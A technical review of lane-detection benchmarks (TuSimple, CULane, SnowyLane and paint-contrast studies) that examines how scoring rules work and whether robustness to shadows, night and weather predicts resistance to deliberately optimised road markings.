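# Lane detection under shadows, glare, bad weather and worn paint: the benchmarks, and whether they predict resistance to adversarial road markings

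## How lane detectors work and how their errors are scored

Lane detection means finding the lines that bound traffic lanes in an image from a car's forward-facing camera. Driver-assistance systems use the result to keep a car in its lane, and map makers use it to draw detailed road maps. Most current lane detectors are neural networks trained on road images with the correct lines marked.

Lane detection is fairly easy in good light and on fresh paint. Night, glare, rain, worn paint and stray shadows make it harder, and researchers have published benchmarks (shared sets of test images with an agreed scoring rule) to measure how much harder. Security researchers have also tried to mislead lane detectors by using a computer search to find a patch, a line or a pattern of light that works, then putting it on the road. Whether a detector that copes well with night and shadows is also harder to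 fool deliberately depends on what the detector returns and what its score measures.

### From camera image to steering

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, define a lane detector as a function that takes an image and returns a set of lane positions. Training adjusts the function to bring those positions as close as possible to the labelled ones. The output is usually a list of image coordinates for each line, such as column 612 at row 400 and column 605 at row 410. The common benchmarks label at most four or five lines per image. The two most important lines mark the sides of the ego lane, which is the lane the car is in.

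A lane-centering system turns these lines into steering. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, describe the steps in OpenPilot 0.7.0, the version they used of an open-source driver-assistance system. Twenty times a second, its model takes a new camera frame and returns a left line, a right line and a predicted driving path, all as positions on the road seen from above. The software averages the predicted path with the midline between the two lane lines to get the path the car should follow. A controller then plans the steering from that path, the car's speed and its current steering angle. For each decision, the system sends the car five small steering commands and caps how fast the angle may change.

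Research detectors output lane lines in the camera's view, where parallel lines converge towards the horizon. To use these detectors for driving, Sato and Chen projected the lines onto the road surface and then took the midpoint between the left and right lines as the path.

How dangerous an error is depends on how far it moves that midpoint. If the detector places the left line 40 centimetres too far left, the target path moves 20 centimetres left, which is unpleasant but survivable. If it mistakes the far line of the neighbouring lane for the car's own left line, and each lane is 3.6 metres wide, the two lines are 7.2 metres apart and their midpoint falls on the painted line between the lanes. An invented line far out on the shoulder does no harm unless the software picks it as one of the two.

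Steering also changes the car's position, which changes what the camera records next. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, on a real or simulated vehicle. The image benchmarks leave it out and score frames one at a time. They also leave out memory between frames. OpenPilot's model carries information over from the previous frame, while the four research detectors that Sato and Chen tested process each image separately.

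### Five ways to describe a line

Lane detectors differ mainly in how the network represents the lines it predicts. Zhang and colleagues sort them into five families, while *PoseDriver* (2026) lists four and *GFSR* (2026) lists three.

Segmentation methods classify every pixel as line or background. SCNN, which Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Spatial As Deep*, produces a separate probability map for each of four lines, takes the position of the strongest response every 20 rows, and joins those points with a smooth curve. Its distinctive layer passes information across the image row by row and column by column, so the visible part of a line affects the prediction where a car covers the rest.

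Row-wise classification locates lane lines row by row instead of labelling every pixel. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) introduced UFLD, which divides a set of fixed image rows into cells. For each lane line, it picks one cell per row or an extra option meaning "no line here". The method is designed for speed, and with four lines, 28 rows and 151 options per row, it computes about 17,000 values, compared with roughly 1.15 million for segmenting an image of 288 by 800 pixels.

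Anchor-based methods start from straight lines at preset positions and angles, and learn how far to bend each one. LaneATT, described in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020), starts with 2,782 anchors and keeps the 1,000 that most often lie near a real line in training. For each anchor, it predicts a confidence, a length and a horizontal offset at every fixed row, then deletes near-duplicates. Preset anchors fit ordinary lanes well, but according to *PoseDriver* they struggle with complex shapes such as a lane that splits into a Y.

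Keypoint methods first find individual points, then group them into lines. Older versions linked each point to its neighbour, so one wrong link could spoil the rest of the line. GANet, introduced by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection*, instead predicts the offset from each point to the start of its line. It groups points whose predicted starts are close together, so a single bad point has little effect on the others.

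Curve-fitting methods predict the parameters of a whole curve at once. *PolyLaneNet* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) returns the coefficients of a polynomial, x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, and a confidence for each line. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* that such abstract coefficients are hard to learn. Their BezierLaneNet instead predicts four control points, which have positions in the image and determine the curve's shape.

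Every family of detector needs a way to locate a line when nothing is visible where it should be. Qin and colleagues call this the "no-visual-clue" problem. In their example, a car covers a line, but the other lines, the shape of the road and the direction of the car are still clues to where it runs. UFLD therefore bases each choice on features from the whole image. LaneATT combines each anchor's features with those from its other anchors, and BezierLaneNet combines the image features with their mirror image, because a line on the left usually has a matching one on the right.

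Filling gaps this way depends on the detector having learned that lane lines are mostly long, smooth and nearly straight. The same learning might make it more likely to mistake a shadow of that shape for a lane line. This is only a guess from the designs, and a detector might equally use the rest of the scene to rule the shadow out.

### Scoring by points: TuSimple accuracy

TuSimple is a set of US highway recordings from 2017, made in good weather, and *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its format: short clips of 20 frames, of which the benchmark labels one. Each label gives a line's horizontal position at fixed rows of a 1280 by 720 pixel image. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one. The main score is then

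accuracy = correctly placed points ÷ all labelled points.

Qin and colleagues add up the points over the whole test set before dividing. The PolyLaneNet paper scores each image and then averages, so an image with two lines counts as much as one with five. The difference usually matters little, but it is one reason to be wary of comparing small differences in scores across papers.

Under a separate rule, the detector has found a line if at least 85% of the line's points are correct, which means at least 34 points for a line with 40 labelled points.

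The denominator of the accuracy formula contains only labelled points, so a detector that finds every real line and also reports a fence shadow as a line still has 100% accuracy. The extra line affects only the count of false detections, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a detector mistakes shadows for lane lines.

### Scoring by area: the CULane rule

CULane is a collection of 1640 by 590 pixel images of Beijing traffic that Pan and colleagues released with SCNN. Its evaluation draws the labelled and predicted lines as strips 30 pixels wide, then divides the area the strips share by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. A prediction counts as a match if its IoU reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, though Pan and colleagues also used a looser one of 0.3.

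It helps to translate 0.5 into pixels. Take two vertical lines of equal height h, with a horizontal distance d between them, where d is less than 30. Their strips share an area of (30 − d)h. Together they cover 60h minus that shared part, which is (30 + d)h. The height cancels:

IoU = (30 − d) ÷ (30 + d).

At d = 10 this is 20 ÷ 40, exactly 0.5, and beyond 10 pixels the prediction fails. The looser threshold of 0.3 raises the limit to about 16 pixels. A slanted line can shift further sideways, because the score depends on the distance between the strips measured at right angles to the line. At 45 degrees, the limit for the 0.5 threshold is about 14 pixels.

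So the CULane rule is stricter than TuSimple's about where a line sits. It is more lenient about a line that goes wrong over part of its length, as a few invented cases for a vertical line show:

| Error in the predicted line | TuSimple: points correct | TuSimple: line found? | CULane: IoU | CULane: line found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels off throughout | 100% | yes | 0.58 | yes |
| 15 pixels off throughout | 100% | yes | 0.33 | no |
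| 25 pixels off throughout | 0% | no | 0.09 | no |
| exact for 80% of its length, far off for the rest | 80% | no | 0.67 | yes |

Once it is settled which lines match, the F1 score combines two fractions. Precision is the share of predicted lines that match a real one, and recall is the share of real lines that the detector found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

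Suppose an image has four labelled lines and the detector returns five, three of which match. Precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. Without the two false lines, precision would be 1 and F1 about 0.86. False lines therefore lower F1, whereas they don't lower TuSimple accuracy. A near miss counts as two errors, because a prediction 15 pixels off is scored as a false line and the labelled line it should have matched is scored as missed.

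Papers also report F1 on TuSimple, using the 85% rule to decide which lines match. Zhang and colleagues do the same on their own images. F1 scores from different benchmarks can therefore be based on different definitions of a match.

Neither rule is closely tied to driving. In the PolyLaneNet paper, Tabelini and colleagues call the TuSimple metric too permissive about local errors and add a second measure that covers only the two ego-lane lines. Sato and Chen see no justification for the 20-pixel and 85% thresholds. They point out that every point has the same weight, although points near the car matter more for steering than distant ones. The score also doesn't depend on whether a misplaced line belongs to the ego lane or to a lane further over. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) proposes measuring how far the car drifts sideways instead, because pixel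 scores don't always match steering results. Nearly all benchmarks still report accuracy and F1, which do reflect changes in a detector's output.

### Lost evidence, chance resemblance and deception

A car is on a straight road in the late afternoon, with a dashed line on its left, a solid line on its right and a metal fence along the verge. A lane detector can fail here in three distinct ways.

Some conditions can make a lane line harder to see. After sunset, a solid line is a faint grey band at the edge of the headlights, and after enough winters there may be hardly any paint left. Darkness and wear don't create anything that looks like a false line, so the detector's natural errors are to miss the real line or place it imprecisely. Rain, blur and camera noise mostly belong in this category too. Zhang and colleagues describe them as lowering the quality of the whole image.

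False evidence of a lane line can also appear by accident. When the sun is low, a roadside fence casts long dark shadows across the lane, and the light between its rails forms bright stripes that can look very much like paint. A detector may report a stripe as an additional line or bend the real line towards it, even though the real line is still in full view. Zhang and colleagues call such features environmental illusions, and their benchmark, LanEvil++, simulates fourteen types of them.

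Someone can also put the false evidence there on purpose. An attacker who wants cars on this road to drift left, and who can run the detector on a computer, can try one drawn line after another and keep whichever moves the detector's output furthest. In one of Sato and Chen's attacks, the search varied the start, end and width of a single line in this way. A marking found by such a search is an optimised marking. It need not look any stranger than the shadow of the fence, and in principle the two could produce the same pixels. The difference is that someone selected the optimised marking for its effect on the detector.

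A shadow benchmark estimates the average damage to lane detection over the shadows its makers collected or simulated, while an attacker looks for the most damaging marking they can make. Over the same set of patterns, the maximum damage is never smaller than the average, and it can be far larger if a few rare patterns do far more damage than the rest. A good benchmark score therefore does not guarantee resistance to attack. It might still be a useful predictor if detectors with low average damage also have low maximum damage, but only experiments can show whether they do.

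Some conditions are hard to classify as either hiding a lane line or adding something that looks like one. Judged by mechanism, a parked car covering twenty metres of a solid line belongs with darkness and worn paint, because it hides evidence and adds nothing that looks like a lane line. Yet LanEvil++ counts vehicles among its environmental illusions, under the heading of traffic obstruction, and uses the term for objects that hide a line as well as objects that resemble one. Pan and colleagues marked hidden and worn-away lines in CULane wherever the context showed where they ran, so a detector that returns nothing behind the parked car loses points. Wet roads are just as hard to classify, because a reflected streetlight can both wash out the paint and add a white or yellow streak.

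### Absolute and relative drop

To measure the effect of any of these difficulties, researchers compare a detector's score on altered images with its score on clean images, meaning images of a scene without the added difficulty. There are two ways to express the loss:

absolute drop = clean score − altered score

relative drop = (clean score − altered score) ÷ clean score.

Zhang and colleagues report a "Gap", the altered score minus the clean score, so their gap of −5 is an absolute drop of 5 points.

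Detectors can rank differently depending on whether the drop in score is absolute or relative. If detector A falls from 90 to 80 and detector B from 50 to 42, A has the larger absolute drop (10 points against 8), but B has the larger relative drop (16% against about 11%). Which one looks more robust therefore depends on the measure a paper reports. A still scores far higher on the altered images, 80 against 42, which is probably what a driver would care about. Weak detectors tend to look good on absolute drop because their scores start low. A detector that scores 10 on clean images cannot drop by more than 10 points.

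## CULane's eight difficult categories

Most published scores for lane detection at night, in glare and in shadow come from CULane, which *CLRerNet* (Honda and Uchida, 2023) calls the de facto standard benchmark of the field. CULane is large and shows real traffic, but it has no pairs of clean and altered images. Its shadow and normal images show different places, so the difference between a model's scores on them is not a drop in the sense defined above and is much harder to interpret.

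### Six cars in Beijing

Pan and colleagues mounted cameras on six vehicles, which different drivers drove around Beijing on different days. They recorded more than 55 hours of video on urban, rural and highway roads and extracted 133,235 frames, over twenty times as many images as TuSimple has. The training set has 88,880 frames, the validation set 9,675 and the test set 34,680. The training and validation frames come from three drivers, and the test frames from three others. Splitting by driver keeps nearly identical neighbouring frames from appearing in both the training and test sets, although both sets come from the same city.

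The researchers sorted the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones. They show an example picture of each but give no written criteria, so the descriptions in this table are based on the category names. The shares come from *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2020). Each image count is the category's share of the 34,680 test images, rounded.

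| Category | What the images show | Share of test set | Images (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none of the difficulties below | 27.7% | 9,600 |
| Crowded | dense traffic, with vehicles covering parts of the lines | 23.4% | 8,100 |
| Night | roads after dark | 20.3% | 7,000 |
| No line | lanes whose paint has worn away or never existed | 11.7% | 4,100 |
| Crossroad | junctions | 9.0% | 3,100 |
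| Shadow | shadows on the road | 2.7% | 940 |
| Arrow | direction arrows painted in the lane | 2.6% | 900 |
| Dazzle light | glare from the sun or from lamps | 1.4% | 490 |
| Curve | bending lanes | 1.2% | 420 |

The difficult categories make up 72.3% of the test set, and three of them (crowded, night and no-line scenes) make up 55.4% of it. Raising a detector's shadow score by 10 points, with no other change, would raise its total F1 by only about 0.3 points, so developers who want a better total have little reason to work on shadows.

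Most of the categories test whether a detector can find lanes with less visual evidence. Painted arrows are the clearest example of something it could mistake for a lane line. Shadows can cause either problem, and CULane puts both kinds in one category. The broad shadow of a building dims the whole road, while the narrow shadow of a lamp post may look like a line.

Curves are hard because of their shape, but CULane has few of them. In *ElasticLaneNet*, Feng, Lan and colleagues (2023) put the proportion at about 2%, compared with more than 90% in SDLane, a dataset with many bends, forks and junctions. On SDLane, their detector reached an F1 of 89.51, compared with 85.04 for CLRNet, an anchor-based detector from 2022. On CULane, CLRNet is about 4 points ahead, and Feng, Lan and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset's lines are mostly straight.

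### Labels for lines that nobody can see

Pan and colleagues labelled hidden and worn-away lines from context because such stretches are common and a driving system still needs the lane's position there. Each image has at most four labels, each a smooth curve. Lines beyond a barrier are not labelled, even when the paint is clear, because the researchers wanted detectors to take account of barriers.

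The no-line score is hard to judge because the labels in these scenes are an annotator's estimates. A predicted vertical line must still be within 10 pixels of the label to count as correct, and two careful people could easily disagree by that much about where an unpainted line belongs. CULane has only one set of labels, so a second annotator's score can't be computed. An F1 of 55 on these scenes might be poor, or fairly close to the best anyone could do.

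A survey of driving datasets, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), reports more ordinary faults in CULane's annotation files. A line's label sometimes moves between frames while the camera car is standing still. In one scene, three lines divide a lane of standard width, although the direction arrow in the middle shows that it is one lane. Some labels stop short of the far end of the road. Pan and colleagues also never specified which four lines to label when a road has more. The raw training and validation labels were incorrect until a new version appeared in April 2018.

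The survey gives examples of these faults but no error rate, and does not check whether images are in the right category. Of the faults it lists, the moving labels probably make detectors hardest to compare. Recent papers also report F1 at a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, at which a vertical line can be at most about 4 pixels off. *GFSR* has an F1 of 81.46 at the usual threshold and 65.01 at the stricter one. If labels move by a few pixels for no reason, some of that difference is label noise, but finding out how much would require measuring the movement.

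### Why crossroads have no F1 score

CULane treats a crossroad as having no lanes, whereas SDLane labels lines wherever a car may drive across the junction. Because CULane's crossroad images have no labelled lines, recall is 0 ÷ 0 and F1 is undefined. Papers instead report the total number of false lines in the category, as Tabelini and colleagues explain under their results table. SCNN produced 1,990 false lines on roughly 3,100 images, or about 0.64 per image. *GFSR* has reduced the total to 880, or 0.28 per image.

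These counts are CULane's only direct measure of how often a detector reports a line where the labels have none, and they are only loosely related to the F1 scores. BezierLaneNet, a curve-fitting detector from 2022, returned 888 false lines, almost as few as *GFSR*, though its total F1 was about 6 points lower. CLRerNet has a total F1 of 81.43, nearly the same as *GFSR*, and 1,540 false lines according to *PoseDriver*.

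The confidence threshold is part of the explanation. Detectors such as CLRerNet give every candidate line a confidence score and keep those that score above the threshold. Lowering it recovers more faint lines at night but also lets through more false lines at junctions. Honda and Uchida found F1 so sensitive to the threshold that they chose it by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training data for testing. Published false-line counts for the same detector can differ a lot. The comparison table in *GFSR*, for example, lists a version of CLRerNet with 1,161 false lines and a total F1 of 81.12.

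A low count of false lines at crossroads is also weak evidence that a detector would ignore a shadow or a planted marking. Many of the false lines counted there may continue a lane across the junction, which would be correct under SDLane's rule.

### From SCNN to the detectors of 2026

In the original 2017 results, SCNN scored an F1 of 90.6 on normal scenes, 66.9 in shadow, 66.1 at night, 58.5 in dazzling light and 43.4 where no line is visible. The table compares these scores with those of CLRNet and two detectors from 2026. The last column shows the share of SCNN's shortfall from 100 that *GFSR* has removed.

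| Category | SCNN (2017) | CLRNet (2022) | *PoseDriver* (2026) | *GFSR* (2026) | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 93.73 | 93.92 | 94.27 | 39% |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 90.62 | 91.66 | 90.50 | 40% |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 82.51 | 81.67 | 83.53 | 50% |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 79.59 | 79.79 | 80.22 | 35% |
| Curve | 64.4 | 74.13 | 76.43 | 77.71 | 37% |
| Night | 66.1 | 75.37 | 76.54 | 76.55 | 31% |
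| Dazzle light | 58.5 | 75.30 | 71.77 | 75.99 | 42% |
| No line | 43.4 | 54.58 | 58.28 | 55.39 | 21% |
| Total | 71.6 | 80.47 | 80.01 | 81.46 | 35% |

Scores have risen most for dazzling light (17.5 points) and shadow (16.6 points). Shadow scenes used to be harder than crowded ones but are now easier. Night scores have risen more slowly. The best among these recent papers is 77.07, from a version of CLRerNet that *SAMIRO* (2025) trained with guidance from a second, pre-trained vision model. Scores for no-line scenes lag far behind those for all other categories, and the best, from *PoseDriver*, is below 60.

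Nearly all of this progress had happened by 2022, when CLRNet's total was 80.47. Four years of further work have added about one point. *DiffusionLane* (2025), which starts from random candidate lines and refines them, reached 81.32. In August 2026, *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* reported gains from 78.95 to 79.09 for one older detector and from 76.58 to 76.75 for another.

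Gains of this size are small compared with the effect of cleaning the training data. Honda and Uchida found that many of CULane's training frames are near-copies, recorded while the car stood still. They removed every frame that barely differed from the one before, which left 55,698 of the 88,880. With no change to the detector, CLRNet's average F1 over five training runs rose from 80.30 to 80.86. *GFSR* uses the same trimmed training set, so part of its lead over the original CLRNet may come from the data rather than its design.

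To trace CLRNet's remaining errors, Honda and Uchida also replaced each candidate line's confidence with its true overlap with the labels, leaving every line where it was. F1 rose from 80.86 to 98.47. The network had therefore already produced a candidate in about the right place for nearly every labelled line, and the errors came from ranking it too low or keeping a worse one. The experiment makes the network look somewhat better than it is, because some candidates will land near almost any line when there are so many. *GFSR*, which builds on the same design, starts from 192 per image.

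Still, confidence does seem to be the weak point. *GFSR* reports a correlation between a candidate's confidence and its true overlap of only 0.40 before the paper's changes and 0.69 after them. A misleading shadow or marking may therefore cause an error just by raising the confidence of a wrong candidate that is already there.

### Shadow images are not normal images with shadows added

*GFSR* scores 10.7 points lower on shadow images than on normal ones, but this gap may not measure the effect of shadows alone, because the two sets of images may differ in other ways. Suppose that most of the shadow images come from narrow, tree-lined streets with parked cars and old paint, and most of the normal images from wide ring roads. To use invented numbers, a detector might score 94 on the ring roads, 86 on the narrow streets under an overcast sky, and 84 on the same streets in sunshine. CULane would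 show a gap of 10 points, of which shadows caused 2. The gap could also understate the harm that a badly placed shadow does, because strong shadows need strong sun, which makes the rest of the paint easier to find.

Results on OpenLane, a dataset of 200,000 images, show that such mixing can be large. OpenLane also has categories for driving conditions, and *PoseDriver* lists scores for each. A mid-sized version of LaneATT scores 31.0 over all the OpenLane images and 34.7 in extreme weather. The extreme-weather images probably show simpler roads, since bad weather would hardly make the lines easier to find and the same detector scores only 17.0 at intersections.

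The remedy is to compare the same scene with and without the difficulty, as LanEvil does in simulation. *HG-Lane* (2026) takes a related approach, adding generated night, dusk, snow, rain and fog images to 5,000 normal ones from CULane without drawing new labels.

CULane's training images come from the same city and recording project as its test images, so they presumably include the same kinds of darkness, traffic and roadside trees. Only the test images are labelled by category, so nobody can look up how many shadow scenes a detector trained on. A high shadow score is evidence that a detector handles shadows on Beijing streets after training on similar ones. It is much weaker evidence that the detector would handle a shadow with an unfamiliar shape, which is what an attacker would look for.

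Each image also has exactly one category, as the shares in the first table add up to 100%. A crowded street at night must be classed as either crowded or night. Liu and colleagues include a rainy night among their sample results, but CULane has no category for rain, so any effect of wet roads is counted in another category's score. Many of the crowded images must also contain shadows. Researchers therefore can't use the categories to test whether two difficulties together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, although real roads often combine them.

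### What a separate shadow score adds

Pan and colleagues tested seven models in 2017: SCNN, the baseline network without SCNN's special layer, three networks that pass information across the image in other ways, and two deeper general-purpose networks. Across the seven, the shadow score rises almost linearly with the normal score. The last column of this table gives the shadow score predicted from the normal score alone, using a straight line fitted to the seven pairs.

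| Model | Normal | Shadow | Shadow score predicted from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseCRF | 81.3 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Baseline | 83.1 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| ReNet | 83.3 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| MRFNet | 86.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.2 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| SCNN | 90.6 | 66.9 | 65.3 |

Across the seven models, each extra point on normal scenes goes with about 1.25 extra points on shadow scenes, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is about 0.99 for night and dazzling light. The number of false lines at crossroads correlates only weakly with the normal score, at about −0.17. ResNet-50 had the third-best normal score but the most false lines, 2,505. The exact values mean little because the sample is small and five of the models share the same base network, but the difference between shadow and crossroads is large.

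In 2017, a detector's normal score predicted its shadow score to within about 3 points. The simplest explanation is that both scores mostly measure general skill at finding lines. Later results fit this explanation. SIM-CycleGAN, a 2020 method designed specifically for dark and shadowed scenes, scored 76.2 on shadow and 69.4 at night. One version of Tabelini and colleagues' LaneATT, which has no special provision for either condition, scored higher on both, at 78.15 and 70.72.

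The pattern is looser among today's detectors. Counting only the version of each detector with the highest total score, nine in *GFSR*'s comparison table score above 93.4 on normal scenes. Their normal scores lie within 0.8 points, but their shadow scores range from 78.3 to 84.0, and the correlation between the two is only about 0.6. GANet and CLRNet are nearly tied on normal scenes, at 93.67 and 93.73, yet CLRNet is 4 points ahead on shadow scenes. Shadow scores separate good detectors, whereas normal scores have too little room left to vary to do so.

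Some of that spread is noise, because the shadow category has only about 940 images and some of them may be near-copies. In *SAMIRO*, a single change to the training method raised the shadow score of RESA, a segmentation detector, from 72.80 to 75.31. It raised one version of CLRNet from 79.92 to 80.71 and lowered another from 81.74 to 80.75. The medium-sized LaneATT scores nearly 2 points higher than the largest one on shadow scenes, despite a lower total score. A difference of one or two points in this category is therefore poor evidence that one detector handles shadows better than another. The 4-point gap between GANet and CLRNet is harder to attribute to chance.

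Even a reliable F1 for the shadow category would not show how often a detector reports lines that don't exist, which matters most for deceptive markings, because F1 combines missed and false lines in a single score. Suppose a set of shadow images has 100 labelled lines. A detector that returns 72 lines, all correct, has an F1 of 0.84. So does a detector that returns 132 lines, of which 97 are correct, even though it may have mistaken shadows for lines 35 times. Published CULane tables usually give only the F1 for each category, so the two detectors would look the same.

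The shadow category also contains any image with prominent shadows, whether or not they resemble paint. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) separately labels areas of road where a shadow looks very much like a lane marking, and lists such shadows among the main causes of false detections. With that label, a tester can count how often a detector draws a line along such a shadow.

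## Tests with snow, rain, faded paint and added image noise

CULane has categories for night and for missing paint, but none for rain, snow or fog. It also has no measurements of paint brightness or road wetness. Other researchers have filled some of these gaps by recording or simulating bad weather, driving production cars over road markings they had measured, and digitally degrading clear images. Nearly all of this work concerns lane lines that become harder to see, rather than things that merely look like lane lines.

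### What driving datasets record of rain, night and snow

For bad weather, *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* recommends BDD100K, a general driving dataset of 100,000 labelled images. The review describes CULane and TuSimple as no longer suitable for lane detection because their roads and conditions vary too little. BDD100K has labels for both weather and time of day, so a tester can select rainy nights, which isn't possible in CULane because each image has only one category. However, *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) notes that BDD100K has relatively few images of fog. According to Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, it also has only a few images of falling snow and none of a snow-covered road.

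Newer lane datasets don't necessarily cover more weather. K-Lane, a Korean dataset from 2022, has 15,382 frames from day and night, all in clear weather. FoggyLane, introduced in *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025), has 1,423 images of foggy roads with labels in both the TuSimple and CULane formats, so existing detectors can run on them directly. The images cover six kinds of scene, with an average of about 240 images each.

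Recorded images of bad weather, like CULane's shadow images, often have no matching clear image of the same place. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors of cars, buses, trucks and people on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The largest relative drop in performance was 62.9%, at night. Because the clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, the weather may not be the only cause. Buses seemed the most sensitive to weather, but some groups are very small, and the fog images contain only 23 buses.

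### SnowyLane: lanes under snow

Snow-covered roads are hard to label because the annotator can't see the lines. Gamerdinger and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all 80,000 frames of their dataset in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a map modelled on German rural roads. The simulator stores the position of every line, so the labels are exact even where snow hides the paint.

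There are 20,000 summer frames and another 20,000 at each of three snow levels. At the low level, the road is wet and the markings are still visible. At the medium level, snow hides parts of the edge markings, and tyre tracks run through it. At the high level, neither paint nor asphalt is visible. Half of the winter frames show delineators, the upright posts beside German rural roads.

The researchers trained three ordinary lane detectors, SCNN, RESA and UFLD, first on summer images alone and then again on winter images. They scored the detectors with TuSimple accuracy but allowed an error of 5 pixels instead of 20. The table gives the results in percent for scenes with delineators.

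| Training images | Test images | SCNN | RESA | UFLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Summer | 92 | 92 | 82 |
| Summer | Low snow | 56 | 55 | 63 |
| Summer | High snow | 4 | 4 | 62 |
| Winter | Low snow | 92 | 92 | 88 |
| Winter | Medium snow | 90 | 90 | 79 |
| Winter | High snow | 75 | 74 | 64 |

After training on summer images alone, UFLD scored 62% on roads with no visible paint, almost the same as on roads with light snow. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that the simulated roads always have two lanes of a fixed width, so the detector could learn the layout in summer and predict it again in winter. Training on heavy snow raised its score by only two points. A high score on hidden lines may therefore mean that a detector has learned what roads usually look like, which would not help it on an unusual road.

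The detectors also made little use of the posts. SCNN, trained on winter scenes with posts, scored 75% in heavy snow when posts were present and 85% when they were absent. The researchers therefore built a second method that uses the posts explicitly:

1. An object detector finds the posts, either in the camera image or in the data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.
2. A smooth curve joins each post to the next one on the same side of the road. It has the same form as the curves in BezierLaneNet.
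3. The software shifts each curve half a metre towards the road, because German posts stand half a metre outside the edge marking.
4. The distance between the left and right posts gives the number of lanes. Posts 8 metres apart leave 7 metres of road after subtracting half a metre on each side, which makes two lanes of 3.5 metres. A further shift of 3.5 metres gives the centre line.

For this method, the researchers measured the share of points within 10 centimetres of the true position on the road. In heavy snow, after training on winter data, the version with a camera and the object detector YOLOv5 reached 74%, as did the best lidar version. The best ordinary lane detector reached 29%. But the camera version is fragile. When trained only on summer data, it scored zero, because white posts that stand out against grass disappear against snow. Adding artificial falling snow to the heavy-snow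 images cut its score from 74% to 12%, while the lidar version still reached 72%.

The comparison with ordinary lane detectors is less reliable than these figures suggest. In light snow, winter training raised SCNN's accuracy in the image from 56% to 92%, but its accuracy on the road fell from 47% to 6%. Better placement in the image should give better placement on the road, so the conversion from one to the other may be faulty. On a separate safety score, based on sideways error and how far ahead the detector can see at the car's speed, SCNN scores 0.98 out of 1 in heavy snow and the lidar version scores 0.91. These results don't show how either method would perform on a real winter road, where posts may be bent, missing or buried.

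### How visible the paint has to be

Road agencies approach the problem from the other side and ask how good the paint must be for a camera to find it. They usually measure two properties. Retroreflectivity is the amount of light that a marking returns towards its source, which at night is the car's headlights. Its unit is the millicandela per square metre per lux, shortened here to mcd. Contrast compares the brightness of the marking, M, with that of the road beside it, R, and there are three common formulas:

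contrast ratio = M ÷ R

Weber contrast = (M − R) ÷ R

Michelson contrast = (M − R) ÷ (M + R).

Paint three times as bright as the asphalt has a contrast ratio of 3, a Weber contrast of 2 and a Michelson contrast of 0.5. Papers often use just the word "contrast" without specifying the measure, so their thresholds can look further apart or closer together than they are.

The most controlled test took place on a closed course in Austria. In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) used a rain simulator, a strong lamp and an open-source driver-assistance system to compare flat painted lines with structured ones, whose raised texture lets water drain away. They measured contrast in the system's video by averaging nine pixels on a stripe and nine on the road next to it. The results for the stretch with the difficult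 conditions and for a clear, dry night were as follows.

| Conditions | Michelson contrast, flat | Michelson contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, clear, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, glare, rain | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
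| Night, glare, wet road | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Water removed most of the contrast and detection fell, but there was no clear minimum contrast needed for detection. The system detected structured lines slightly more often on the wet night with glare than on the clear, dry night, although the contrast was only about an eighth as high. Certad and colleagues think this is because the software also uses edges and other features of the road. Across the five conditions, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones. On the dry stretch before the rain simulator, both correlations were negative. Extra contrast probably stops helping once there is enough of it, although five conditions are too few to be sure. Two of the four authors work for a maker of road-marking materials, and the paper recommends making structured markings mandatory.

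For *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* (2021), researchers at the Norwegian Public Roads Administration and two universities drove a 2018 car for 200 km on ordinary dry roads around Oslo, by day and night. The car's lane departure warning system recorded whether it had found the right-hand edge line. A laser instrument on the same car measured that line's retroreflectivity and contrast, averaged over each 30-metre stretch.

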